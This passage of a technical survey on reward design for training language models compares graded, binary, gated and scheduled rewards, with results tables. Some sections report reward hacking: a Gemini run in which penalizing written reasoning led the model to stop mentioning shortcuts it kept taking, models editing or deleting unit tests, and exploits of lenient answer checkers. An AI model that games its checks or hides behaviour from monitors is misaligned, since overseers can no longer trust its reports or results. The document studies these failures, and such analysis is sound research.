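| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The graded reward never gave a clear advantage at pass@1, and it was about 2 percentage points worse at pass@16 in all four comparisons. Two points is about eight of the 403 test problems, so any single difference could be chance, but the consistent direction is evidence against the idea that partial credit broadens what a model can solve. For 97% of the training problems, either both GRPO runs of the DeepSeek model could solve the problem or neither could.

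The graded reward sped up early training with GRPO, but less so with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies partial credit while full solutions are scarce. Weighting difficult tests more heavily did not help. With that weighting, the DeepSeek model reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16.

A lack of distinct scores was not the cause, since 77.5% of groups with any variation contained at least three different scores. Li and colleagues then took 392 problems on which no sampled program had passed every test, applied one small update based on the graded reward, and measured whether a known correct program had become more likely. Its probability hardly changed, because different programs in the same group pushed the model in opposite directions.

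One of these problems asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A brute-force program that divides very large integers passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. A program closer to the correct method had a logical error and passed fewer tests. The graded reward therefore gave the brute-force program a positive advantage and the more promising program a negative one. This kind of conflict occurred in 225 of the 392 problems.

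That count depends on the judgment of a language model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the candidate reference solutions and classified the failed programs. It counted a program as unhelpful if its main algorithm differed from the reference. Many programming problems have more than one good algorithm, so the true number of conflicts may be lower. The finding that the update had a negligible effect does not rely on these labels, but the effect was measured as progress toward one particular solution.

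Sun and colleagues found the opposite on robot puzzles, but their model solved none of them at first. Li and colleagues' models could already solve many of their problems, so the graded reward could help less.

### Penalties on written reasoning

A penalty is an added negative reward, and a model can sometimes avoid it by changing what it writes instead of what it does. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The forum post *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reproduces the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

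During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the model took about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts at the end of training as at the start.

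In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Both the accident and the comparison come from Google's own analysis, and the affected run was small and not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

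This exploit is harder to detect than padding or empty answers, which are obvious from a few completions. A developer who read the reasoning would have seen fewer shortcuts and concluded that the penalty was working. A process reward model that penalizes suspicious steps may create the same pressure, because it also scores the text of the reasoning.

### Exploits of binary checks

Binary rewards also have loopholes, such as lenient answer extraction. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a checker that accepts the reference answer anywhere in the text would give full marks to a list of all thousand numbers. Stricter extraction closes that loophole but more often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form.

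In programming tasks, models can also exploit the reward by tampering with the tests. *Steering RL Training* describes a setup for studying reward hacking in a small model, where the grader calls a function containing all the test cases and the model can overwrite it. In related experiments, models have edited the expected results, changed how the program compares values or deleted the tests. Replacing a binary reward with the share of tests passed does not prevent this, because a program that controls the tests can pass all of them.

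A graded score can make a loophole easier to find. A binary check reinforces an exploit only after the model has sampled one that works completely, so a sufficiently rare exploit may never appear in training. A graded score can reward partial progress toward it. But once a model has found an exploit that passes a binary check, that exploit earns as much as an honest solution.

In one mixed run, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on both rewards but doubled the process scores. Until step 360, only wrong answers were highly repetitive. At step 361, the first long and repetitive answers passed the correctness check, and by step 365 both the reward and the accuracy had collapsed. The researchers attribute the collapse to these answers, which the verifier accepted because it did not check for repetition. The process reward model did not catch them either, since its training data contained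 no such text. Because the run also used doubled process scores, it doesn't show that the binary reward alone would have caused the collapse. When the researchers gave repetitive answers a reward of 0, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

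## Tying the graded score to the correctness check

Models gain reward through padding, empty promises and trivial programs because a dense score can rank a failed attempt above a successful one. Developers can prevent this by ranking completions first by the correctness check, and using the dense score only to rank completions with the same result. A persuasive wrong answer then gets a lower reward than any accepted answer, as long as the check correctly rejects it.

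### How often checkers and reward models are wrong

Tao and colleagues measured the errors of several checkers on 750 answers that three language models gave to 250 mathematics problems. Half of the problems have answers in formats that checkers tend to reject, and an 8-billion-parameter model solved each of the others less than 5% of the time. Two of the rule-based checkers come with verl, a software package for reinforcement learning. Tao and colleagues counted an answer as accepted by AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, if the model scored it at or above a threshold.

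| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl), rule-based | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| math_verify (verl), rule-based | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify library, rule-based | 38.6% | 1.6% |
| general-verifier, a trained language model | 49.5% | 6.3% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold of 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold of 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

The rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer, but even the best of them rejects nearly a third of the correct ones. For example, the Math-Verify library rejected a correct list of ten numbers because the model gave the two halves in the opposite order from the reference. At a low threshold, the reward model accepts far more correct answers, but also almost half of the wrong ones. At the high threshold, it is worse than math_verify at both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. Ordinary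 problems with simple numerical answers would produce fewer wrong rejections than this set.

When answers were hard to check, training on the reward model's score alone raised the average score from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, but made the model less accurate. Its accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems, fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and almost zero at step 150. When answers were easy to check, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

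### How HERO scores a group

Tao and colleagues designed HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) to keep the reward model's detail without letting it overrule the check. For each prompt, the rule-based verifier first splits the group into accepted and rejected completions. The reward model scores all of them, and the program rescales the scores within each part:

rejected: r = −α + 2α × (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s + ε)

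accepted: r = 1 − β + 2β × (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s + ε)

Here s is the reward model's score, the lowest and highest scores are those within the same part, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rejected completions get rewards between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β, so every accepted completion outranks every rejected one if α + β is below 1. Tao and colleagues set both α and β to 0.05 for easily checked problems and 0.1 for the others, well within that limit.

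Suppose a group has five completions and α = β = 0.05. The last two columns show each reward minus the group mean, first for HERO and then for the binary reward.

| Verdict | Reward-model score | HERO reward | HERO reward minus mean | Binary reward minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 7 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Accepted | 4 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Rejected | 6 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.40 |
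| Rejected | 3 | −0.01 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| Rejected | 1 | −0.05 | −0.45 | −0.40 |

The reward model scores the third completion higher than the second, but the second earns 0.95 and the third 0.05. The rescaling uses only relative positions, so it would spread rejected scores of 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02 over the same range as scores of 1, 5 and 9. If only one completion passes the check, its score is both the lowest and the highest among the passing completions, and it earns 0.95.

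The last step multiplies every reward in the group by a weight for the prompt:

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−k(σ − σ̄)))

σ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for this prompt, and σ̄ is its running average over prompts. The purpose is to emphasize prompts on which the completions differ in quality. Tao and colleagues' training settings list a minimum weight of 0.4, a maximum of 3.0 and k = 6, although their description of the method gives a milder range of 0.5 to 2 with k = 5. With the training settings, a prompt whose σ is half a point above average gets a weight of 2.88, and one half a point below gets 0.52. AceMath's scores vary by several points, so the weight works almost like a switch. It also favors prompts on which the reward model is merely erratic, since the standard deviation cannot distinguish errors from real differences in quality.

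### What HERO improved

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and the weaker OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. Training either base model directly was often unstable, so they first fine-tuned each on 2,000 of its own correct solutions. They then ran reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, 2,000 with hard-to-check answers, or 1,000 of each. They tested the models on four mathematics sets with easily checked answers and two with hard-to-check answers. For the hard-to-check sets, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with the reference. Each cell in this table gives the average on the easily checked tests, followed by the average on the hard-to-check tests.

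| Model and training problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easily checked | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, hard to check | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, half of each | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |
| OctoThinker-8B, easily checked | 38.1% / 28.7% | 37.6% / 30.3% | 40.1% / 32.6% |
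| OctoThinker-8B, hard to check | 35.4% / 30.9% | 34.6% / 27.8% | 41.0% / 34.6% |
| OctoThinker-8B, half of each | 35.6% / 30.1% | 35.4% / 28.2% | 40.2% / 33.2% |

After fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B scored 48.2% and 47.1%, and OctoThinker-8B scored 33.3% and 27.0%. HERO has the highest average in all twelve comparisons, which would be unlikely if it had no benefit. The size of the benefit is much less certain. HERO's 9.2-point lead over the verifier on the hard-to-check tests comes largely from one set, HardVerify-Math, where accuracy rose from 61.0% to 73.2%. Each model answered that set's 250 problems only once. When OctoThinker-8B was trained on the same kind of problems, HERO scored 28.4% on that set, below the verifier's 31.6%.

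Tao and colleagues' training curves also show how noisy the measurements are. All runs for a given model started from the same fine-tuned version, yet before the first update, MATH500 accuracy was 69.2% for the verifier run and 72.8% for the HERO run. The models were identical at that point, so the 3.6-point difference is noise. The averages in the table for the easily checked tests are more reliable because they come from eight sampling seeds, but each still describes a single training run.

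Training Qwen3-4B on the hard-to-check problems is the best test of what happens when the verifier gives little signal. With the verifier alone, accuracy on the easily checked tests fell slightly. HERO finished 9.4 points above the verifier-only run, but the reward model alone finished 7.7 points above it. When the verifier rejects nearly everything, HERO is mostly a reward model with a narrow range of scores. OctoThinker-8B gained more from combining the two signals, finishing 5.6 points above the better of the two used alone.

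Tao and colleagues generated solutions to 40,000 problems and ran the verifier on them. They took the easily checked training problems from those whose solutions passed and the hard-to-check ones from those whose solutions failed. A solution can also fail because it is wrong, so the second group probably contains harder problems as well as awkward answer formats. In the reward-model results, the scores on all four easily checked tests are identical for Qwen3-4B trained on hard-to-check problems and on the mixed set, which is probably a copying error. The 79.6% reported on MATH500 for those runs also cannot come from the end of training if accuracy had collapsed by step 150.

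A more lenient binary check may provide much of the same benefit. Tao and colleagues also used a general-purpose language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge whether each answer matched the reference. Qwen3-4B, trained on those verdicts for easily checked problems, scored 62.5% on the hard-to-check tests, achieving more than half of HERO's gain over the rule-based verifier. With the mixed training set, the scores were nearly equal, at 63.3% for the language-model judge and 64.1% for HERO. On the easily checked tests, training with the judge was no better than training with the rules when the training problems were easy to check, and HERO led by 3.9 points.

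### Which parts of HERO matter

Tao and colleagues compared variants of HERO and plain weighted sums on Qwen3-4B, trained on the easily checked problems. Their figure for hard-to-check problems in these comparisons is the HardVerify-Math score alone, so it is not comparable with the two-test averages above.

| Training reward | Easily checked tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 58.3% | 61.0% |
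| Weighted sum, 10% verifier | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Weighted sum, 50% verifier | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Weighted sum, 90% verifier | 55.9% | 60.4% |
| HERO without graded scores | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| HERO, graded scores for accepted answers only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| HERO, graded scores for rejected answers only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| HERO, both | 62.0% | 73.2% |
| HERO, both, without prompt weights | 60.8% | 69.4% |
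| HERO, both, with α = β = 0.1 | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| HERO, both, with α = β = 0.2 | 59.4% | 68.6% |

The best weighted sum did about as well as the verifier alone. Tao and colleagues say that such mixtures often destabilize training, but these scores show only that adding the reward model didn't improve results. The sum with 90% of the weight on the verifier should behave most like the verifier alone, yet it did worst of the three on the easily checked tests. Chance variation between runs may explain this.

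Grading the rejected answers helped more than grading the accepted ones, which fits the argument that a dense reward is most useful when every answer in a group fails. Using a reward model ten times larger made little difference, with scores of 62.8% on the easily checked tests and 71.4% on HardVerify-Math.

Wider ranges did worse on these training problems. On the mixed training set, a width of 0.1 did best, with 58.8% and 71.4%, compared with 56.4% and 68.8% at 0.05. The main results use the best width for each training set, as measured on the same test sets. The verifier alone has no width to tune. At a width of 0.2, HERO's lead over the verifier on the easily checked tests shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.1.

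For each prompt with both accepted and rejected answers, Tao and colleagues also estimated the probability that the reward model would score an accepted answer above a rejected one. The median was 0.92 and the mean 0.79, and for 13.7% of these prompts the ranking was close to random. But HERO uses the verifier to separate accepted from rejected answers, and uses the reward model's scores to rank answers within each of those two sets. This test does not measure how good those rankings are.

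### Whether the narrow range stays narrow

HERO's narrow ranges are meant to keep the reward model's influence small, but when all completions in a group get the same verdict, GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes this, just as it cancels a small weight in a weighted sum of the two rewards. Suppose the verifier rejects all four completions and their reward-model scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6. With α = 0.05, the rewards are −0.05, −0.03, −0.01 and 0.05. Their mean is −0.01 and their standard deviation is 0.037, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. With α = 0.2, the advantages would be the same. In a group with both accepted and rejected completions, the check still ranks the accepted ones above the rejected ones.

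The prompt weight cancels in every group, mixed or uniform, because it multiplies all the rewards, not just the graded part. Under standard GRPO, the weighting step would therefore do nothing, and the improvement from 69.4% to 73.2% that Tao and colleagues attribute to it would be due to chance. A reader raised this objection on the paper's Hugging Face page. Tao and colleagues replied that they had removed the advantage normalization during training and had forgotten to mention it. The version published at ICLR 2026 still does not mention the change.

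This answers the objection for their own runs, but not for anyone who implements the published formulas in ordinary GRPO software. The reply also doesn't make clear what they removed. If they removed only the division, the best of the four rejected completions has an advantage of 0.06 before weighting and between 0.02 and 0.18 after. A single accepted completion among four has an advantage of about 0.7 before weighting, so the reward model's influence is small, as intended. If they also stopped subtracting the mean, each completion's advantage is its weighted reward, and training would reinforce accepted answers strongly but push only weakly away from rejected ones.

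The verifier-only run may not have used the same normalization, in which case some of HERO's lead could come from this change instead of the graded score. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an idea of how large that effect might be by comparing four changes to GRPO's normalization or baseline for a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Averaged over two random seeds, accuracy ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points. Removing both the length normalization and the division by the standard deviation gave 52.9% and 54.4% for the two seeds, compared with 52.6% for a standard run. An effect of that size could explain part of HERO's 3.7-point lead on the easily checked tests, but little of its 12-point lead on HardVerify-Math.

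### Scoring the reasoning only when the program passes

A stricter design gives failed completions no graded score at all. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply this rule to programming, in a method they first called Posterior-GRPO. The model writes its reasoning and then a program, and the reward is

r = format + passed + (passed × quality)

Format and passed are each 0 or 1, and a program passes only if it succeeds on every unit test. Quality is a reward model's score, from 0 to 1, for the reasoning as a whole. It is therefore a graded reward rather than a step-level one, although Fan and colleagues call it a process reward. In the correct format, a failed program always earns 1 and a passing program earns between 2 and 3.

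Every failed program in the correct format gets the same reward, so a group in which all programs fail still gives no update. The quality score therefore cannot help the model find its first solution to a problem. It matters when several programs pass, including when all of them do, and it then has much more influence than HERO's score. If three of four programs pass with quality scores of 0, 1 and 1, the failed program gets a reward of 1 and the others get 2, 3 and 3, for a mean of 2.25. The passing program with poor reasoning is below the mean, so training makes it less likely. With HERO's range of 0.05 and eight completions, an accepted answer is always above the mean unless every completion is accepted.

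To train the reward model, Fan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce improved and degraded versions of it. The reward model learned to score the better version in each pair higher. The team then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct for 1,600 steps. Average accuracy over nine programming scores was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after GRPO with the format and test rewards only, and 58.5% with the quality score added. The model also wrote 23.4% fewer tokens on the LiveCodeBench problems.

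On LiveCodeBench, the quality score raised accuracy from 58.5% to 68.3% on easy problems and from 15.1% to 20.8% on medium ones. Accuracy on hard problems stayed at 9.7%, as expected from a reward that adds nothing until a program passes. The percentages match sets of about 41 easy and 53 medium problems, so the gains are roughly four easy problems and three medium ones. With the same reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 51.5% on three mathematics tests, compared with 48.0% with GRPO. The reward model made no difference on MATH500, and on the 2024 AIME the improvement was two problems out of 30.

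Fan and colleagues also tested the gate by training for 500 steps with each of three reward formulas, all using the same reward model. Adding the quality score to every program's reward did worst. The score approached its maximum of 1 within the first 50 steps while performance on LiveCodeBench stagnated. Multiplying the quality score by the share of tests passed did better, but not as well as counting the quality score only when a program passed every test. With this strict gate, the quality score rose slowly and performance kept improving. These were short single runs, but only the formula changed, so they isolate the gate's effect better than the comparison with GRPO does.

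### Shifting step-level scores by the outcome

The method in *PRPO* combines the check with step-level scores by addition. It divides each completion into up to six segments, cutting where entropy peaks, and a process reward model gives each segment a score from 0 to 1. The advantage of every token in a segment is

A = (segment score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome reward − group mean)

The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with a penalty for answers longer than 1,024 tokens. The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a score uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

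If half of a group is correct, the second term adds 1 to every token in a correct answer and subtracts 1 from every token in a wrong one. A segment that scores 0.9 has a first term of 1.38, so in a wrong answer its advantage is 0.38 and training reinforces it. Likewise, a segment that scores 0.1 in a correct answer has an advantage of −0.38. Step-level rewards are meant to do this, but it means that, unlike in HERO, the correctness check does not limit the process reward model.

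The correctness check restrains the process scores less as the success rate falls, which leaves the model more exposed to errors in those scores. With seven correct answers out of eight, the outcome term for the wrong answer is −1.75, which even a perfect segment score cannot offset. With one correct answer out of eight, the term for each wrong answer is only −0.25, so training reinforces any segment that scores above 0.57. If every answer is wrong, the term is zero and the process scores alone determine the update.

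On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 61.2% with GRPO and 64.4% with the shifted scores. Adding the average segment score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%, and the worst-step method from *Stop Summation* gave 64.2%. The 0.2-point difference between the shift and the worst-step method is one problem out of 500, so the experiment supports using process scores but does not show that the shift is the best way to use them. The 7-billion-parameter version gave similar results, with 69.8% for GRPO, 71.0% for the average, 71.4% for the worst-step method and 72.0% for the shift.

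*PRPO* shows that the combination can be fragile. When the process scores were standardized with the current group's mean and standard deviation instead of fixed constants, accuracy peaked at 64.0% and then fell to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. Once most segments score about 0.95, a sound segment that scores 0.8 is far below average and gets a large penalty. With the fixed constants, the same segment gets a positive value of 1.04 before the outcome term.

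The second test changed where the segments begin and end. Accuracy fell from 49.8% before training to 29.8% with segments of equal length and to 2.4% with random boundaries. *PRPO* suggests that such segments mix sound and faulty reasoning, so any score reinforces faulty reasoning or penalizes sound reasoning. Both runs included the outcome term, but it did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

### When the check itself is wrong

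These designs handle wrong rejections and wrong acceptances differently.

| Method | Correct answer rejected | Wrong answer accepted | All answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERO, α = β = 0.05 | Earns at most 0.05 before weighting | Earns at least 0.95 before weighting | The reward model ranks them |
| *ReCode* | Earns only the format reward | Earns the full reward for passing, plus the quality score | No update if all have the same format |
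| *PRPO* | Every token loses, but high-scoring segments may still gain | Every token gains, but low-scoring segments may still lose | The process scores decide |

Tao and colleagues present HERO partly as a remedy for correct answers that the verifier wrongly rejects, because the reward model can score them higher than other rejected answers. This makes little difference in a group that has both accepted and rejected answers. If the verifier accepts three of eight answers and wrongly rejects a fourth, the binary reward gives the fourth an advantage of about −0.38, without dividing by the standard deviation. HERO raises that to about −0.3 at best, so training still makes the correct answer less likely.

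The reward model can help more when the verifier rejects every answer to a problem. This may be common when the reference answer has an unusual format, since the verifier will then reject even correct answers. HERO can rank the correct answers first in such a group, but only if the reward model scores them above the rest. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model was trained mainly on answers that programs could check, so it may be less reliable on these problems. After training on hard-to-check problems, HERO outperformed the verifier alone on the hard-to-check tests by 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.8 for OctoThinker-8B.

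It is also unclear how often the verifier in these experiments made such errors. Tao and colleagues identify it in their results as verl's version of math_verify, which accepted 68.4% of correct answers on the difficult set, but in an appendix as the separate library, which accepted 38.6%.

Rule-based mathematics checkers rarely accept wrong answers, but unit tests accept faulty programs more often. If a faulty program passes, HERO's narrow range would let the reward model lower its reward by at most 0.1 before weighting. The wider range in *ReCode* allows a larger correction, since a program that passes with poor reasoning can earn a full point less than one that passes with good reasoning. A wide range helps when the reward model is right and the check is wrong, but does harm in the opposite case.

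Fan and colleagues' data suggest that the quality of the reasoning often doesn't match the test result. They had a language model judge the reasoning in 33,146 solutions where the program followed it. Of the 8,184 solutions that passed, 62% had flawed reasoning, and of the 24,962 that failed, 34% had flawless reasoning. Solutions with flawless reasoning passed 27% of the time, and those with flawed reasoning 23%. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 91 of 100 sampled cases, so its mistakes could account for some of the mismatch. The gate gives no credit for sound reasoning when the program fails, and when the program passes, only the reward model can catch flawed reasoning. On 219 pairs of good and bad reasoning about programming problems, Fan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the better one higher 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

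## Changing the weights during one training run

HERO and *ReCode* rank the correctness check above the dense score from the first step of training to the last. A reward schedule instead lets one signal dominate early in the run and the other late. In its simplest form, the reward at training step t is

r(t) = w(t) × binary + (1 − w(t)) × dense

where w(t), the weight of the binary reward, lies between 0 and 1. A dense-first schedule starts at w = 0 and ends at w = 1, either by jumping at one step or by rising evenly over many. A binary-first schedule runs the other way. In most published tests, the dense term is a graded reward for the whole completion.

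### Reasons for starting with either reward

The usual argument for starting with the dense reward is that a model with no successes learns nothing from a binary one. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, calculated the size of this effect in a simple case, where a learner has to choose a number close to a target. Training time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance if the reward falls off smoothly with distance, but exponentially with the square of the starting distance if the reward is almost zero except near the target. By their formula, starting six target widths away instead of four multiplies the training time by about 9,000 with the sparse reward and hardly changes it with the dense one.

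A penalty for effort makes the sparse case worse. The learner may settle on doing nothing, because that always saves effort, while trying to reach the target almost never brings a reward. Vastola and colleagues overcome these problems by changing the amount of exploration or the difficulty of the task, not the reward. But in their equations, widening the target is equivalent to exploring more, so the argument should also apply to reward schedules.

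Training ends with the binary reward because partial credit can rank a useless approach above a promising one. For example, an approach that always earns a graded score of 0.6 but is never correct outranks one that succeeds 5% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, until the dense weight falls below 1/12. If the binary weight w rises evenly from 0 at step 50 to 1 at step 150, the ranking reverses only around step 142.

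Partial credit can also do harm at the start of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers outputs that should satisfy two constraints, with a reward of 0.5 for each. If the model initially satisfies one constraint much more often than the other, it may learn only the easier one, whereas it can learn both with a binary reward for satisfying both. Suppose the model meets the easy constraint half the time and the hard one 2% of the time, independently. The average partial reward is 0.26, so an output that meets only the easy constraint is above average and becomes more likely. With the binary reward, the same output is slightly below average. In other cases, the model can learn both constraints quickly with partial credit but fail to with the binary reward.

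Switching from a binary to a dense reward also helps once the model solves most problems. When every answer in a group is correct, the binary reward gives no signal, but a dense score can still improve other qualities, such as brevity. However, training then ends on the reward that is easier to exploit. In preliminary runs for *COBALT* (2026), models trained on the share of tests passed learned to keep writing partly correct programs. The final version instead uses fixed reward levels: 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing fewer, and −0.1 for passing none. This keeps some partial credit throughout the run but rewards a correct program much more than a nearly correct one.

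Schedules can also change the weight of a penalty. *Self-Credit* (2026), a method for training search agents, penalizes repeated failed searches heavily at first and more lightly later. The heavy early penalty is meant to stabilize the agent's searching, and the lighter one to allow more exploration. Dense-first schedules, by contrast, are meant to help exploration at the start.

### Why a gradual change can act like a sudden one

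GRPO's division by the standard deviation interferes with gradual schedules because it cancels the dense score's weight in any group where every completion fails. Apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator, the advantages in such a group are the same at w = 0.99 as at w = 0, and they become zero only at w = 1.

In groups with some successes, the binary reward takes over gradually. But a model that rarely succeeds has few such groups, so a smooth schedule trains it mostly on the dense score for the whole transition and then removes that score in a single step. No constant mixture has the same effect, because any dense weight above zero keeps producing updates from groups with no successes. This is one mechanical reason timing could matter.

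He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, avoid the problem by discarding groups in which all answers are right or all are wrong. They train a model to answer questions using a search tool. The main reward is the overlap between the model's answer and the reference, and three auxiliary rewards cover finding enough evidence, reasoning well and correcting wrong answers. To stop the model from favoring these over accuracy, they multiply them by

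a(t) = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T) / 10))

where T is the total number of steps. The multiplier stays close to 1 for most of a long run, reaches 0.5 when 90% of the run is over, and falls from 0.88 to 0.12 within 40 steps. Because the width of the drop is fixed, the final value depends on the length of the run. It is 0.12 after 200 steps, but practically zero after 1,000. He and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 5.8% over earlier methods, which also reflects their new rewards, filtering and weighting by difficulty.

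### Both orders on grade-school mathematics

Subramanyam Sahoo compared the two orders directly in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*. Each run trained a small set of added parameters in Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on GSM8K problems, using one random seed, and Sahoo tested each trained model on 100 other problems. The binary reward gave 1 for a correct answer and 0.2 for the required layout, capped at 1. The continuous reward combined the closeness of the answer (40%), the probability of the text under a language model (25%), surface signs of reasoning such as length and step words (20%), and agreement between the reasoning and the answer (15%). Both schedules moved evenly from one reward to the other between steps 50 and 150.

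| Reward | Test accuracy | Stability index | Step of "convergence" | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40% | 0.862 | 5 | 0.287 |
| Continuous | 28% | 0.911 | 4 | 0.589 |
| Continuous to binary | 33% | 0.755 | 4 | 0.588 |
| Binary to continuous | 33% | 0.904 | 4 | 0.589 |

With 100 test problems, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for each accuracy and about 7 for the difference between two accuracies. The binary reward's 7-point lead over the schedules is therefore within one standard error. Its 12-point lead over the continuous reward is 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive. These standard errors reflect only the choice of test problems, and different random seeds would add more variation.

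Sahoo claims in the abstract that the hybrid rewards improve convergence speed and stability over both pure rewards, but the table does not support this. The continuous reward has the highest stability index, and the continuous-to-binary schedule has the lowest. The schedules "converged" at step 4, the same step as the continuous reward and one step before the binary reward. Sahoo defines convergence as the step at which accuracy first reached its maximum, but the weights do not begin to change until step 50, so at step 4 each schedule was still identical to one of the pure rewards. The training accuracies in the appendix are all multiples of one eighth, so each probably comes from about eight completions. With so few, chance largely determines when accuracy peaks.

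The appendix also contradicts the main text. Its configuration shifts the weights between steps 3 and 7 and samples two completions per problem instead of four. If Sahoo used those settings, the continuous-to-binary run trained on the binary reward for all but the first few steps, yet it scored 7 points below the pure binary run. The binary-to-continuous run would likewise have been nearly the same as the continuous run, yet it scored 5 points higher. These gaps would then mainly reflect variation between nearly identical runs.

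Two other figures are hard to explain under either configuration. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the stability index, 1/(1 + variance), should be at least 0.8. The reported 0.755 must be a different quantity or a mistake. Both schedules have almost the same average reward as the continuous run. With the weights in the main text, the binary reward gets half the total weight over each schedule, so the average should be nearer 0.44 if each reward stayed close to its average in the pure runs.

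The continuous reward may have done worst because it barely penalizes a near miss. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 90 gets 93% of the closeness score. Closeness counts for 40% of the total, so the mistake lowers the total by less than 0.03 through closeness, and a response can offset that by using more step words. The experiment is some evidence against this particular dense reward but very little evidence about schedules.

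### Partial credit in travel planning

Two larger studies used TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions, then writes an itinerary. An itinerary passes only if it satisfies every commonsense rule, such as not repeating a restaurant, and every user requirement, such as a budget.

*Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a dense reward with five terms: the share of commonsense rules satisfied, the share of user requests satisfied, and one point each for satisfying all the rules, satisfying all the requests, and passing overall. The semi-sparse version keeps the last three terms, and the sparse version keeps only the last. All three give zero reward to a plan in the wrong format. The staged runs started with the dense reward, then switched to the semi-sparse and finally the sparse one. These stages lasted 100, 300 and 100 steps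 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 50, 350 and 100 steps for a 32-billion-parameter model.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the same sequence on smaller models. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model. In the staged runs, they then made five passes through 1,000 training queries: two with the dense reward, two with the semi-sparse reward and one with the sparse reward.

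The table shows the share of 1,000 test queries that passed. The first two rows give averages over five runs with 95% confidence intervals. The starting rates in the last three rows were measured after fine-tuning.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Dense throughout | Semi-sparse throughout | Sparse throughout | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.0% | 39.9 ± 4.3% | 13.3 ± 23.2% | 0.0% | 27.1 ± 12.6% |
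| Qwen3-32B (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.6% | 42.3 ± 8.0% | 44.1 ± 9.4% | 44.3 ± 14.1% | 47.0 ± 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (Wu, Sun and colleagues) | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Wu, Sun and colleagues) | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Wu, Sun and colleagues) | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

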